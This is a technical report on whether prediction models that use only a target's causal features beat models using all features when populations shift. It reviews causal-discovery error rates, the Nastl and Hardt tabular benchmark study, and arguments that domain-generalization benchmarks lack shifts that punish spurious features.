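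$$\frac{\sigma^2 F}{n-F-1} - \frac{\sigma^2 k}{n-k-1}$$

to the expected error. When n is much larger than F, this is roughly σ²(F − k)/n. The extra error is the most that mistakes in the selection can cost before using every column becomes the better choice.

Suppose the boundary consists of 20 independent causes of weight 0.5, the noise variance is 1, and there are 1,000 training cases. Least squares using only these 20 causes has an expected error of 1.02. The table shows how many causes a selection with no wrong features can miss and still do better than a model using all features.

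| Features recorded | Error with all features | Causes the selection can miss and still do better |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.04 | 0 |
| 200 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 400 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 600 | 2.50 | 5 |
| 800 | 5.02 | 15 |

In a dataset with an ordinary number of columns, leaving out one moderately strong cause increases prediction error more than including all the redundant columns. The last rows overstate how much graph error is tolerable with most modern methods, because these methods handle redundant columns much better than least squares does.

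### How much recall is enough?

Recall is the share of the true features that a selection contains, and precision is the share of the selected features that are true ones. When Wan and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the true boundary, missing a feature always harmed prediction more than adding a redundant one, but the ratio of the two effects varied between methods. For the lasso, the ratio was very large because an added column did almost no harm. For ridge regression, it shrank as tables became wider and surplus columns became more harmful.

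They then fitted a simple model that predicts the benefit of a selection from the numbers of features it keeps, misses and adds. Plotting its predictions against precision and recall shows which selections should beat using every feature. For TabPFN, a selection needs recall above roughly 0.8 to do so. The fitted model explains 76% of the variation in TabPFN's results but only 44% in ridge regression's. It treats all features as equally important, so a selection that misses one very strong feature could do badly even with recall above 0.8.

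On this map, a perfectly correct set of parents may count as a poor selection. If a target has four parents, four children and no other features in its boundary, the parents alone have a recall of 0.5. This low recall reflects the in-domain loss, since leaving out the children is a mistake when there is no shift.

Leaving out the children's other parents also makes predictions worse. Wan and colleagues compared the full boundary with a set containing only the target's parents and children. The full boundary did better by 10 to 17 percentage points with ridge regression at every table width, and by 11 to 21 points with TabPFN on tables of 200 to 800 features.

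### What discovery algorithms find

An analyst with real data has to estimate the boundary, and Wan and colleagues tried three algorithms for doing so. GES searches for the whole graph that best fits the data. Grow-Shrink and HITON-MB search only around the target, using statistical tests of whether a feature still carries information about the target once other features are known. The last three columns give the share of tasks in which the estimated boundary predicted better than all features.

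| Features | Algorithm | Precision | Recall | Wins with ridge | Wins with TabPFN | Wins with XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | GES | 0.83 | 0.33 | 7% | 1% | 14% |
| 40 | Grow-Shrink | 0.84 | 0.69 | 49% | 21% | 49% |
| 40 | HITON-MB | 0.76 | 0.43 | 11% | 5% | 25% |
| 200 | Grow-Shrink | 0.57 | 0.75 | 99% | 37% | 78% |
| 200 | HITON-MB | 0.82 | 0.49 | 58% | 1% | 56% |

At 40 features, no algorithm helped in more than half of the tasks with any of these three methods. The algorithms were mostly too cautious. The features they selected were usually right, but they missed many others, and missing a right feature does more harm here than including a wrong one. At 200 features, Grow-Shrink had the lowest precision in the table, with more than 40% of its selected features wrong, but it also had the highest recall and the most wins. Its recall of 0.75 is just short of the level that the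 map implies for TabPFN, and its features still did worse than all features in most TabPFN tasks.

The algorithms also ran out of time on large feature sets, where a good selection would have been most useful. GES finished 9% of its runs at 80 features and none at 100, and the other two reached their limit at around 200. The number of possible tests grows steeply with the number of features, because each test can condition on many combinations of the others.

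Because children of the target count as correct features here, these figures can't show how well a causal-feature predictor would survive a shift.

### Parents, boundary and all variables in clinical simulations

Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues (2020), in *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling*, compared the parents with the boundary directly, using the correct graph. They simulated 100,000 datasets, each with 10,000 patients, a yes-or-no outcome and 24 other variables. They measured calibration by the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies, so lower scores are better. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, turn out to have the disease.

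In the 62,159 datasets where every method produced a score, logistic regression averaged 0.0196 with the boundary (about four variables on average), 0.0198 with all 24 variables, and 0.0221 with the parents alone (about two variables). These differences are small. The model with all 24 variables beat the boundary model in 43% of the datasets, while the model with only the parents beat it in just 8%.

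This ranking is weak evidence about the value of the parents. The simulated probability of the outcome was exactly a logistic function of its parents, so with unlimited data the parents-only model would be perfectly calibrated. The gaps must come from sampling noise in fitting the models and measuring their calibration, which can raise some models' scores more than others. A model can also be well calibrated but uninformative, for example if it gives every patient the average risk.

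Some of the same researchers later added shifts between populations. In *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023) drew a causal graph from the medical literature and fitted its equations to data from 1,737 participants in an Alzheimer's study. They used these equations to simulate a training population and four changed ones. In the graph, cognitive impairment had eight parents, including age, education and the level of tau protein in spinal fluid, and five children, including brain volumes and a cognitive test score.

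When the average age fell from about 73 to 35, the calibration score of logistic regression worsened by 0.009 with the parents, 0.031 with all 16 variables and 0.300 with only the children. When the equation for tau changed, the score worsened by 0.014 with all variables but did not worsen with the parents. However, the all-variable model remained better at ranking impaired people above unimpaired ones in every population.

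The large gap here is between the model using only the children and the models using other feature sets. The parents had only a small advantage over all variables, and in the age experiment the ranges across repeated simulations overlapped heavily. The choice of shifts helps explain this, since all four acted on age, a gene or tau, which are parents of the outcome in this graph, and none acted directly on a child. Under such shifts, the relation between the full set of variables and the outcome should stay the same, so the all-variable model's slightly worse performance probably comes from the imperfect fit of logistic regression. A shift in how doctors measure brain volume, for example, would have been a harder test for that model.

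Fehr and colleagues also generated the data from the graph they used to choose the predictors, so the parents were correct by construction.

### Scoring an estimated graph

Developers of causal-discovery algorithms use three common scores, and none of them measures the accuracy of a target's parent set:

- **Structural Hamming distance**, as before, counts the missing, extra and reversed arrows.
- **F1** combines precision and recall for arrows into one number between 0 and 1. It is twice their product divided by their sum, and an arrow counts as right only if it points the right way.
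- **Structural intervention distance** is Peters and Bühlmann's count of wrong answers about interventions. For every ordered pair of variables, one calculates the effect of the first on the second by adjusting for the first variable's parents in the estimated graph, then counts the pairs for which this gives the wrong effect.

A graph with three variables shows how they differ. Suppose smoking causes diabetes, diabetes causes high blood pressure, and there are no other arrows. Each row below describes an estimated graph with one mistake.

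| Mistake | Hamming distance | F1 | Intervention distance | Causal-feature predictor of diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra arrow from smoking to blood pressure | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | Correct |
| No arrow from smoking to diabetes | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | Misses smoking |
| Arrow between smoking and diabetes reversed | 1 | 0.50 | 3 | Misses smoking |
| Arrow between diabetes and blood pressure reversed | 1 | 0.50 | 3 | Includes blood pressure |

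The second and third mistakes produce the same predictor but different intervention distances. The last two mistakes score the same on all three measures, but one predictor lacks a cause and the other includes a child. These errors can harm predictions by very different amounts after a shift.

### Error rates on the 2026 benchmarks

The best current algorithms get a large share of arrows wrong when they have only observational data. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems: 1,000 with anonymous variables, 100 that imitated processes such as hospital care or credit decisions, and 100 that followed scientific equations. Each method received 1,000 rows. The table gives average F1 scores without interventions for some of the methods.

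| Method | Anonymous systems | Imitated processes | Scientific equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause (pretrained) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| TabCausal (pretrained) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GIES (graph search) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| PC (independence tests) | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| NOTEARS (continuous optimisation) | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Regression in a random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.62 means that 38% of the arrows in the estimated graph are wrong and 38% of the true arrows are missing from it. The last row is a control that orders the variables at random. NOTEARS, a widely used method, did no better than this control in any of the three groups.

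FoundCause had an average Hamming distance of 27 on the imitated processes, whose true graphs contain 25 to 67 arrows. For comparison, a graph with no arrows has a distance equal to the number of true arrows. The pretrained methods learned from simulated systems, and Li and colleagues warn that the methods' scores may partly reflect similarities between those systems and the test.

In a separate paper, *TabCausal*, the same group (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had tested its own method on anonymous systems of 5 to 20 variables. The method, also called TabCausal, reached an F1 of 0.81 without interventions. In CausalArena, with 10 to 100 variables and a wider range of equations, it reached 0.50. An error rate from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on another table, even for the same algorithm.

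In simulation, TabCausal was much more accurate when 200 of the 1,000 rows came from known interventions. Its F1 rose from 0.81 to 0.95, its average Hamming distance fell from 5.6 to 2.2, and its intervention distance fell from 11.0 to 2.9. But most tables used for prediction contain no rows from known interventions.

Causal graphs are even harder to recover from real data. Li and colleagues also scored methods on 13 public datasets with known graphs, including data on protein signalling, cloud computing and laboratory devices. TabCausal had the best F1 without interventions, at 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the random-order control. Its F1 was 0.42 on the seven datasets with interventions.

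The distance measures ranked the methods differently from F1. LiNGAM, which assumes linear effects and non-normal noise, had the lowest F1, 0.13, but also the lowest Hamming and intervention distances, where lower is better. A method that draws few arrows can get a low Hamming distance by avoiding wrong ones, but every arrow into the target that it misses leaves a cause out of the predictor.

### Graphs damaged on purpose

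Two 2026 studies introduced errors into a correct graph and measured how much the results worsened, although neither measured prediction in a new population. *Use What You Know* (Reuter, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) studied a neural network that estimates the effect of an intervention from observational data. For each pair of variables, a user can also specify that the first causes the second, directly or indirectly, that it does not, or that the relation is unknown.

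Across 100,000 simulated cases, Reuter and colleagues took a fraction of the correct entries about causal relations and either changed them to "unknown" or replaced them with their opposites. Reversing entries made the estimates worse quickly, while withholding them did so only gradually. In a two-variable example where the data cannot reveal the causal direction, the network averages over both possibilities if the user supplies no direction. If the user supplies the wrong one, the network gives the answer that would be right if that direction were true. The researchers conclude that someone unsure about a causal relation should leave it blank.

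That advice doesn't carry over directly to choosing features for a predictor. A wrongly directed edge gives a wrong effect estimate even if the population never changes, but a child mistaken for a parent improves predictions until its relation to the target shifts. A feature also can't be marked "unknown" in a feature set, so an analyst who doubts whether it is a parent has to either include it and risk a false cause or exclude it and risk missing a real one. The closest equivalent to marking it "unknown" is a method such as anchor regression, which can reduce a feature's weight without removing it.

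*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses a causal graph of the features to explain which ones drive a model's output. The paper compares three kinds of damage to the graph, using a simulation of developing cells to check whether the method ranks the genes that control development above the others. With the correct graph, the method scored 97.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is a perfect ranking.

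| Damage to arrows among the controlling genes | 25% of arrows | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| Extra arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Damage to arrows among background genes, which play no part in development, left the score between 96 and 98 even when it affected 75% of those arrows. So the location of errors mattered far more than their number, as it does for a predictor.

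Extra arrows did little harm because the method learned to give them almost no weight. However, Michiels and colleagues kept every true arrow and added only arrows that did not create a loop, so no extra arrow could make an effect of a gene look like one of its causes. The equivalent mistake in a predictor is including an unneeded feature that is not an effect of the target. Mistaking an effect of the target for a cause corresponds to reversing an arrow, which was the most damaging error in this experiment.

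### From wrong arrows to wrong features

None of these studies varied graph error and shift strength together. A calculation can connect the two, starting with the chance that an algorithm finds exactly the right parents. Suppose the target has four parents and four children, and the algorithm finds all eight connections but gets each direction wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The parent set is fully correct only if all eight directions are right, and the chance of that is

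$$0.9^8 = 0.43$$

An algorithm that gets 90% of directions right gets the parent set wrong more than half the time. It misses at least one parent 34% of the time and wrongly includes at least one child just as often. To find exactly the right parents 90% of the time, it would have to get fewer than 1.4% of directions wrong.

Algorithms also miss connections and invent new ones. Let r be the chance of reversing a true arrow, m the chance of missing it, and f the chance of drawing an arrow into the target from an unrelated feature. With p parents, c children and b unrelated features, the chance of a fully correct parent set is

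$$(1-m-r)^p\,(1-r)^c\,(1-f)^b$$

Missing an arrow to a child doesn't matter here, because the child stays out of the parent set either way. In a table of 25 features like the one for diabetes, with four parents, four children and 17 unrelated features, setting r and m to 0.1 and f to 0.02 gives a 19% chance of selecting exactly the right parents. We can't get these rates from the F1 scores above, because those scores combine reversed, missing and extra arrows from the whole graph.

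A predictor built on an incorrect parent set can still do better than one that uses all features. Suppose the target in the earlier model with four children also has four independent parents, each with weight 0.5. The next table shows the causal-feature predictor's error, averaged over all the mistakes that wrong edge directions can produce. The all-feature model's error is 2.76 when all four children shift by 2, and 1.20 when one child shifts by 5.

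| Chance of getting each direction wrong | Chance of a fully correct parent set | Average error, all children shift by 2 | Average error, one child shifts by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 66% | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 43% | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| 30% | 6% | 1.94 | 2.01 |

When all the children shift together, the causal-feature predictor keeps a clear advantage even if the algorithm gets 30% of directions wrong and almost never finds the right parents. When only one child shifts, the predictor loses that advantage once the algorithm gets about 4% of directions wrong. The acceptable error rate therefore depends mainly on the kind of shift.

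Which model does better also depends on whether mistakes occur together. Many algorithms use the direction of one arrow to work out the next, so one error can cause others. In the extreme case, all eight directions are right 90% of the time and all eight are wrong the other 10%. Each arrow is still wrong 10% of the time, but when one child shifts by 5, the average error is 1.05 instead of 1.46, which is lower than the all-feature model's 1.20. Two algorithms can therefore have the same rate of wrong directions, yet one leads to a better predictor than the all-feature model and the other to a worse one.

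## What happened when causal and full feature sets were compared on real tables?

In 2024, Nastl and Hardt tested causal and full feature sets on 16 prediction tasks with natural shifts between populations, and found no task where the causal features clearly predicted better. The study started the current dispute over whether causal-feature predictors are useful in practice. The causal features may have had no clear advantage because the shifts did little harm to models that use every column, or because the lists of causes left out too much.

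### The tasks and the lists of causes

Fourteen of the sixteen tasks come from TableShift, a 2023 benchmark by Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt that measures how well tabular models work on populations other than the one they were trained on. The other two use US surveys of medical spending and household finances. Every task has a yes-or-no outcome, and the training and test populations are split by a recorded characteristic, such as region or insurance type.

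Nastl and Hardt sorted the columns using published research, information from government agencies and advice from a doctor who works in intensive care. They used three labels:

- **Causal:** the feature almost certainly affects the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects the feature.
- **Arguably causal:** the feature is causal, or it affects the target but the target may also affect it, or it plausibly affects the target.
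- **Anti-causal:** the target almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue.

The arguably causal list therefore contains the whole causal list. The table gives seven of the tasks.

| Task | Test population | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Respondents who are not White | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| High income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
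| Unemployment | People without a high-school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | The US South | 54 | 36 | 8 | 0 |
| Sepsis | Patients in intensive care for over 47 hours | 40 | 39 | 5 | 0 |
| Death in hospital | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | 0 |
| Correct answer in an online tutor (ASSISTments) | 10 schools left out of training | 15 | 13 | 9 | 0 |

The causal lists are deliberately short, and the researchers acknowledge that the lists may omit real causes. The arguably causal lists are much broader, containing more than 80% of the columns in 7 of the 16 tasks, so comparing them with the full table often means comparing two nearly identical sets.

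### How they chose the models

The researchers trained 12 to 23 kinds of model on each feature set, including boosted trees such as XGBoost, neural networks and several methods designed for shifting populations. For each task and feature set, the procedure was as follows:

1. Split the training population into 80% for fitting, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing.
2. Try 50 settings of each method and keep the one with the highest accuracy on the tuning data.
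3. Measure the accuracy of the chosen models on new cases from both populations.
4. Discard any model that another model with the same features beats in both populations, and any that does worse in-domain than always predicting the most common outcome.

The tuning used no cases from the test population, which matches the situation of an analyst who has to choose a model before seeing any outcomes in the new population.

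### All features did best in every task, allowing for error bars

Models using all features had the highest accuracy in both populations in all 16 tasks, up to error bars. The causal features therefore had no clear win, though they did not necessarily lose clearly in every task, because some of the differences are tiny. The out-of-domain accuracies plotted for the different feature sets range from roughly 82.5% to 83.5% in the diabetes task and from about 60% to 80% in the income task. The arguably causal features also did at least as well as the causal features in all 16 tasks, again up to error bars.

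In 7 tasks, models with only the causal features essentially predicted the most common outcome for everybody. A classifier does this when it never puts anyone's risk above 50%. Education and smoking might separate people with an 8% risk of diabetes from people with a 20% risk, which would be useful to a doctor, but the classifier would still label all of them non-diabetic. Nastl and Hardt found that their conclusions also held for balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy among people with the outcome and among people without it. But balanced accuracy also depends only on the final labels, so it can't detect these differences in risk either.

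Another comparison measured how much accuracy each model lost when the population changed, regardless of its starting accuracy. In 7 tasks the all-feature models lost significantly less. The causal models lost less only when predicting death in hospital, and they did so by always predicting the most common outcome. That isn't useful robustness, because the accuracy of a constant prediction depends only on how common the outcome is. In the diabetes task, for example, labelling nobody diabetic loses 4.7 points of accuracy between the two populations because diabetes is more common in the second.

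On the eight tasks with enough training populations, Nastl and Hardt also tested five methods that search for invariance. One was invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a representation of the features that has the same best classifier in every training population. None of the five did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

### Effects of the target improved the predictions

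Five tasks had features that the researchers judged anti-causal: income, unemployment, diabetes, hypertension and poverty. In all five, adding these features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved out-of-domain accuracy. The linear model predicts this when the target's children don't shift, or shift by less than the threshold at which they become harmful. Mistaking these features for causes would therefore have improved out-of-domain accuracy.

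However, the anti-causal features alone did about as well in-domain as a constant prediction in all five tasks, and in two they did extremely badly out of domain. The earlier invented example shows how features that seem to have no value alone can still improve a larger model. High blood pressure raised the chance of diabetes from 6% to 18%, which isn't enough to change anyone's predicted label, but the same evidence could move someone already at 40% above 50%.

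Columns with no obvious causal link to the target were useful too. When Nastl and Hardt removed such columns one at a time, out-of-domain accuracy dropped significantly in several cases. For example, a person's relationship to the head of the household helped predict income and food-stamp use, and the hospital helped predict sepsis. The researchers suggest that these columns act as proxies for causes missing from the table, such as economic circumstances or the kind of patients a hospital serves.

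### Could one wrong label explain the result?

To check whether an expert had mistakenly put a harmful feature on the causal list, the researchers removed each causal feature in turn and retrained the models. Except in ASSISTments, no model trained on a reduced list had higher out-of-domain accuracy than models trained on the full table. Adding one feature at a time to the arguably causal lists left out-of-domain accuracy about the same or improved it. These tests required training about 170,000 models.

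These tests can't show how many mistakes a causal-feature predictor tolerates, because it already did worse than the model using all features before the researchers changed its feature list. They show that no single feature wrongly listed as a cause was responsible for the gap. They provide less evidence about missed causes, because the researchers didn't try adding features to the causal lists one at a time, and several strong causes could be missing together.

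Another test trained four of the best methods on 500 random feature sets for each of 14 tasks. No random set significantly outperformed the full table, again except in ASSISTments. This is good evidence that better subsets are uncommon, but weak evidence that none exists. For example, if each of the 25 diabetes columns had an even chance of selection, a random set would include all four causal features and none of the six anti-causal ones once in 1,024 draws on average, so 500 draws would have only a 39% chance of producing such a set. A set with all 17 arguably causal features and no anti-causal ones would occur about once in 8.4 million draws.

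### The ASSISTments exception

In ASSISTments, the task is to predict whether a student answers a problem correctly on the first attempt. The training data come from about 700 schools and the test data from 10 others. Every random feature set that beat the full table omitted the column for the skill the problem tests, such as rounding, and so did the reduced causal list that beat the full table.

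The skill almost certainly affects whether a student answers correctly, so leaving out a cause improved predictions in this case. Nastl and Hardt report that the mix of skills differs greatly between the training and test schools, but they don't explain the result. If the model had learned the true effect of each skill, a different mix should not have hurt its predictions. One possible explanation is that some skills were rare in training, so the model estimated their effects badly. Another is omitted-variable bias. If stronger students tend to practise certain skills, and the table doesn't record ability well, the model's estimate of a skill's effect will include some of the effect of ability. Its predictions will then be wrong in schools that assign skills differently.

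A researcher following the causal graph would have kept the skill column, so the exception doesn't favour causal selection. But it shows that a correctly identified cause can be harmful when the other conditions for invariance fail.

The causal list for this task may also contain a false cause, the number of attempts the student made on the problem. A student who answers correctly the first time doesn't need a second attempt, so this column looks at least partly like an effect of the target.

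### What discovery algorithms selected

Nastl and Hardt also used the algorithms PC, FCI and ICP to choose the causes. PC and FCI both test for conditional independence, but only FCI allows for unrecorded variables. ICP, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed, searches for invariant feature sets.

| Algorithm | Tasks tried | Tasks with any parents found | Parents found |
|---|---|---|---|
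| PC | 14 | 4 | Diabetes: high blood pressure. Unemployment: occupation, worked last week. Income: age, working hours, occupation, employer insurance. Food stamps: children in the household, public health coverage |
| FCI | 14 | 1 | Diabetes: high blood pressure |
| ICP | 6 | 1 | A set for unemployment |

PC selected a few false causes and missed many likely ones. The experts had classified one of its nine choices as causal, four as arguably causal, two as anti-causal and two as neither. They had listed 31 causal features for the same four tasks, and PC found only one of them, age as a cause of income. For diabetes, both PC and FCI chose only high blood pressure, which the experts considered an effect of the disease. Both algorithms therefore reversed an edge and missed every expected cause.

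All of the algorithms' selections did worse than the arguably causal features. However, the test was not ideal for PC and FCI. The tables mix categories with continuous measurements, so the researchers divided each continuous variable into five bins before running the independence tests, and binning discards information. PC can also find a connection without determining its direction, so a result of "no causal parents" doesn't necessarily mean that it found no connection to the target.

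Newer score-matching algorithms would have needed 2.88 tebibytes of memory for the income data. On a sample of 1,000 people, one of these algorithms failed to finish on any of the three tasks tried. Another found no causes of diabetes or income, and the only cause of unemployment it found was being born in South Dakota.

### How much accuracy did each feature set lose?

*When Shift Happens* gives average accuracies for eight of the same tasks, using Nastl and Hardt's feature lists. The last column is the difference between the two accuracies.

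| Method | Features | In-domain accuracy (%) | Out-of-domain accuracy (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Causal | 81.24 | 69.92 | 11.32 |
| XGBoost | Arguably causal | 84.84 | 76.72 | 8.12 |
| XGBoost | All | 85.22 | 77.00 | 8.22 |
| Neural network | Causal | 80.51 | 69.70 | 10.81 |
| Neural network | Arguably causal | 81.93 | 73.84 | 8.09 |
| Neural network | All | 83.64 | 73.29 | 10.35 |

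With XGBoost, the model using only causal features was 3.98 points less accurate in-domain than the model using all features. Under the shift, the all-feature model's accuracy fell by 8.22 points. If the causal model had kept its in-domain accuracy of 81.24%, it would have been 4.24 points more accurate than the all-feature model under the shift, but its accuracy fell by 11.32 points, which left it 7.08 points behind.

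The causal model's accuracy also fell, so the shift harm H is only the extra accuracy the all-feature model lost compared with the causal model, which was 8.22 − 11.32 = −3.10 points. The all-feature model was already ahead before the shift, and the shift increased its lead.

The neural network showed a different pattern. With the arguably causal features, it scored 1.71 points lower in-domain than with all features, but lost 2.26 points fewer when the population changed, so it finished 0.55 points ahead. This matches the trade-off in the theory, a small in-domain loss for a slightly larger gain in stability. The arguably causal features also finished ahead with Group DRO, which tries to reduce the error in the worst-off training group, and VREx, which penalises differences in error between training populations.

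These small leads are not strong evidence for causal selection. Each figure averages five random settings of a method, and the table gives no error bars. Poor tuning may also explain part of the difference. Group DRO's in-domain accuracy was 78.40% with all features and 83.76% with the arguably causal ones. Extra features can't reduce the best achievable in-domain accuracy, so a gap this large suggests that the method made poor use of the full feature set. XGBoost with all features had the highest out-of-domain accuracy of any combination. The table is also not an independent replication, since it uses Nastl and Hardt's tasks and feature lists.

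### Were the causal lists missing causes?

With only causal features, XGBoost scored 7.08 points below the all-feature model out of domain. Adding the arguably causal features reduced that gap to 0.28 points. The interpretation depends on which of the two feature lists is closer to the target's true parents.

| If the true parents are | In-domain loss G | Extra shift harm to the all-feature model | Tolerance | Graph-error cost of the causal list |
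|---|---|---|---|---|
| The causal list | 3.98 | −3.10 | −7.08 | 0 |
| The arguably causal list | 0.38 | 0.10 | −0.28 | 6.80 |

If the causal lists were right, using only causes made performance much worse and gave no protection. If the arguably causal lists were right, the causal lists did badly mainly because they missed causes, and a correct selection would have done almost as well as the full table. The tolerance is negative in both cases, so XGBoost could tolerate no error in the graph on these tasks. But the cases differ greatly in how much of the poor performance came from using only causes and how much came from errors in the lists.

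The truth is probably somewhere between them, but there is strong evidence that the causal lists miss some causes. The list for death in hospital contains only age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. It has nothing about how ill the patient is, although the full table has hourly measurements of blood pressure, oxygen and other vital signs, so it almost certainly omits some direct causes of death in intensive care. Nastl and Hardt excluded the vital signs from the causal list because they are partly proxies for the patient's health and doctors also use them to choose treatments.

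The arguably causal lists surely include some false causes. The diabetes list, for example, contains the number of recent days in poor physical health, which may be as much an effect of the disease as a cause. The tables also lack some causes. The diabetes table has no column for age, although the risk of type 2 diabetes rises with age. Heart disease, high cholesterol and past strokes also become more common with age, so they can partly stand in for it, but a model restricted to causes would lose that information. *When Shift Happens* argues that this kind of hidden confounding explains the advantage of using all features.

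Even a complete list of causes would not guarantee invariance if their effects varied from place to place. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists generally don't expect causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes appear to have improved learning much more in Tennessee than in California.

### When one classifier is best in every population

Nastl and Hardt offer a simple reason why using all features might work well on such tables. A positive reweighting of a population changes how common certain kinds of people are without removing any kind. If the populations are positive reweightings of one another, the classifier with the lowest error in one also has the lowest error in the others.

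This needs a condition that their statement leaves out, which is that the weights depend only on the features. Write x for a person's recorded features and w(x) for the weight given to people with those features. Then

$$P_{test}(x, y) = w(x)\,P_{train}(x, y), \qquad \text{so} \qquad P_{test}(y \mid x) = P_{train}(y \mid x)$$

People with the same features have the same risk in both populations. The best classifier predicts "yes" whenever that risk is above 50%, so it is the same in both. If the weights also depend on the outcome, the risk and the best classifier can differ between populations. Suppose people with certain features have a 40% risk, and the new population contains twice as many of them with the disease but the same number without it. Their risk becomes 57%, and the best prediction changes from "no" to "yes". But if the measure is classification accuracy, a change in risk from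 10% to 30% doesn't change the best prediction, because both are below 50%.

When the condition holds, an all-feature model that is nearly optimal in training is also nearly optimal in the new population. Causal features can't do better, even with a perfect graph. A model that leaves out important columns can also lose much more accuracy than the full model. For example, suppose a disease affects 20% of people without a symptom and 70% of people with it. The symptom is present in 30% of the training population and 60% of the test population.

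| Model | Accuracy in training population | Accuracy in test population |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the symptom | 77% | 74% |
| Ignores the symptom | 65% | 50% |

The first model predicts the disease for everyone with the symptom, which is the best rule in both populations, but it loses 3 points because more people now have an uncertain outcome. The second model estimates everyone's risk at 35%, so it predicts that nobody is ill and loses 15 points. In XGBoost's results, the causal features also started lower and lost more.

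Reweighting could explain the 16 results, but they don't prove that it does. If it does, the tasks lacked the kind of shift that causal features are supposed to protect against, which is the main criticism of using these tasks to judge causal selection.

### Later tests on tables

Later studies of shifts in tabular data have mostly compared models instead of feature sets. *LimiX* (2025) introduces a pretrained network for tables and tests it on 10 TableShift datasets. LimiX had the best accuracy both in and out of domain, and two other pretrained networks, TabICL and TabPFN-v2, were competitive. The paper attributes LimiX's advantage partly to the causal structure of its synthetic training data. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of causal structure. It also doesn't show whether such a network would do better with only the target's causes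 as input.

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests pretrained networks on three real datasets with three types of shift. It claims to be the first such evaluation, although the LimiX tests came earlier. Its stated aim is to relate the networks' in-domain and out-of-domain performance, which is again a question about models rather than about which columns to include.

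*CAFE* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much missing causes hurt performance. Its method uses causal structure to guide the automatic construction of new features, so the model isn't restricted to the target's parents. In one test, the researchers removed true parents from a synthetic version of an industrial dataset about making materials. With one parent removed, CAFE's performance fell by 2.1%, but it was still 4.3% ahead of GRFG, a competing method for constructing features. With three removed, its lead shrank to 1.2%. Both methods lost the same columns, so the test represents causes that nobody recorded, not recorded causes that an analyst overlooked.

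## Do these benchmarks contain the shifts that would favour causal features?

The 16 tabular tasks on which all-feature models did best are a fair test of causal features only if some of their shifts make non-causal features misleading. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most popular benchmarks for prediction in new populations contain no such shifts. They call these benchmarks misspecified because researchers use them to measure robustness to spurious correlations, but relying on those correlations does no harm on the test data. A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps in training but can break elsewhere, such as the link between cows and grassy backgrounds in photographs.

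### Accuracy on the line

Researchers often train many models on the same data and plot each model's in-domain accuracy against its out-of-domain accuracy. On many benchmarks the points lie close to a rising line, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". One common interpretation is that spurious correlations can't matter much in practice. On this view, if the models with the highest in-domain accuracy also do best elsewhere, the patterns they rely on must mostly hold elsewhere too.

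Salaudeen and colleagues draw a different conclusion. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and find that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. On their account, a benchmark that shows the line does not test for this reliance, so good results on it show only that patterns in the training data also held in the test set.

### When does a shift make spurious features harmful?

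An earlier workshop paper by the same lead author, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives the condition in words: the non-causal correlations must either reverse in the new population or have a sufficiently lower signal-to-noise ratio there. A small classification model shows why either change would work and how large it must be. The formula and figures are this report's own calculations.

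Suppose the outcome Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Among people with outcome Y, a stable feature Z has mean aY and a spurious feature W has mean bY, each with independent noise of variance 1. The best model that uses both features computes aZ + bW and predicts +1 when the total is positive. In the test population Z behaves as before, but W has mean b′Y and noise variance τ². A model that uses only Z is then more accurate when

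$$\frac{a^2 + b\,b'}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2\tau^2}} < a$$

The left side is the average of the total for people with Y = +1, divided by the total's standard deviation. The right side is the same ratio for Z alone. A larger ratio means a more accurate model. A ratio of 0 gives 50% accuracy, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%.

With a = b = 1, the stable model is right 84.1% of the time in every population. The accuracy of the model using both features depends on what happens to W:

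| Spurious feature in the test population | Accuracy using both features |
|---|---|
| Unchanged (b′ = 1, τ² = 1) | 92.1% |
| Half as strong (b′ = 0.5) | 85.6% |
| 41% as strong (b′ = 0.41) | 84.1% |
| Unrelated to the outcome (b′ = 0) | 76.0% |
| Reversed (b′ = −1) | 50.0% |
| As strong, but with three times the noise variance (τ² = 3) | 84.1% |
| As strong, but with eight times the noise variance (τ² = 8) | 74.8% |

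The stable model can therefore do better than the model with both features without a full reversal. It does so once W has lost about 59% of its strength, or once W's noise variance has more than tripled. A milder shift lowers the accuracy of the model with both features but leaves it ahead.

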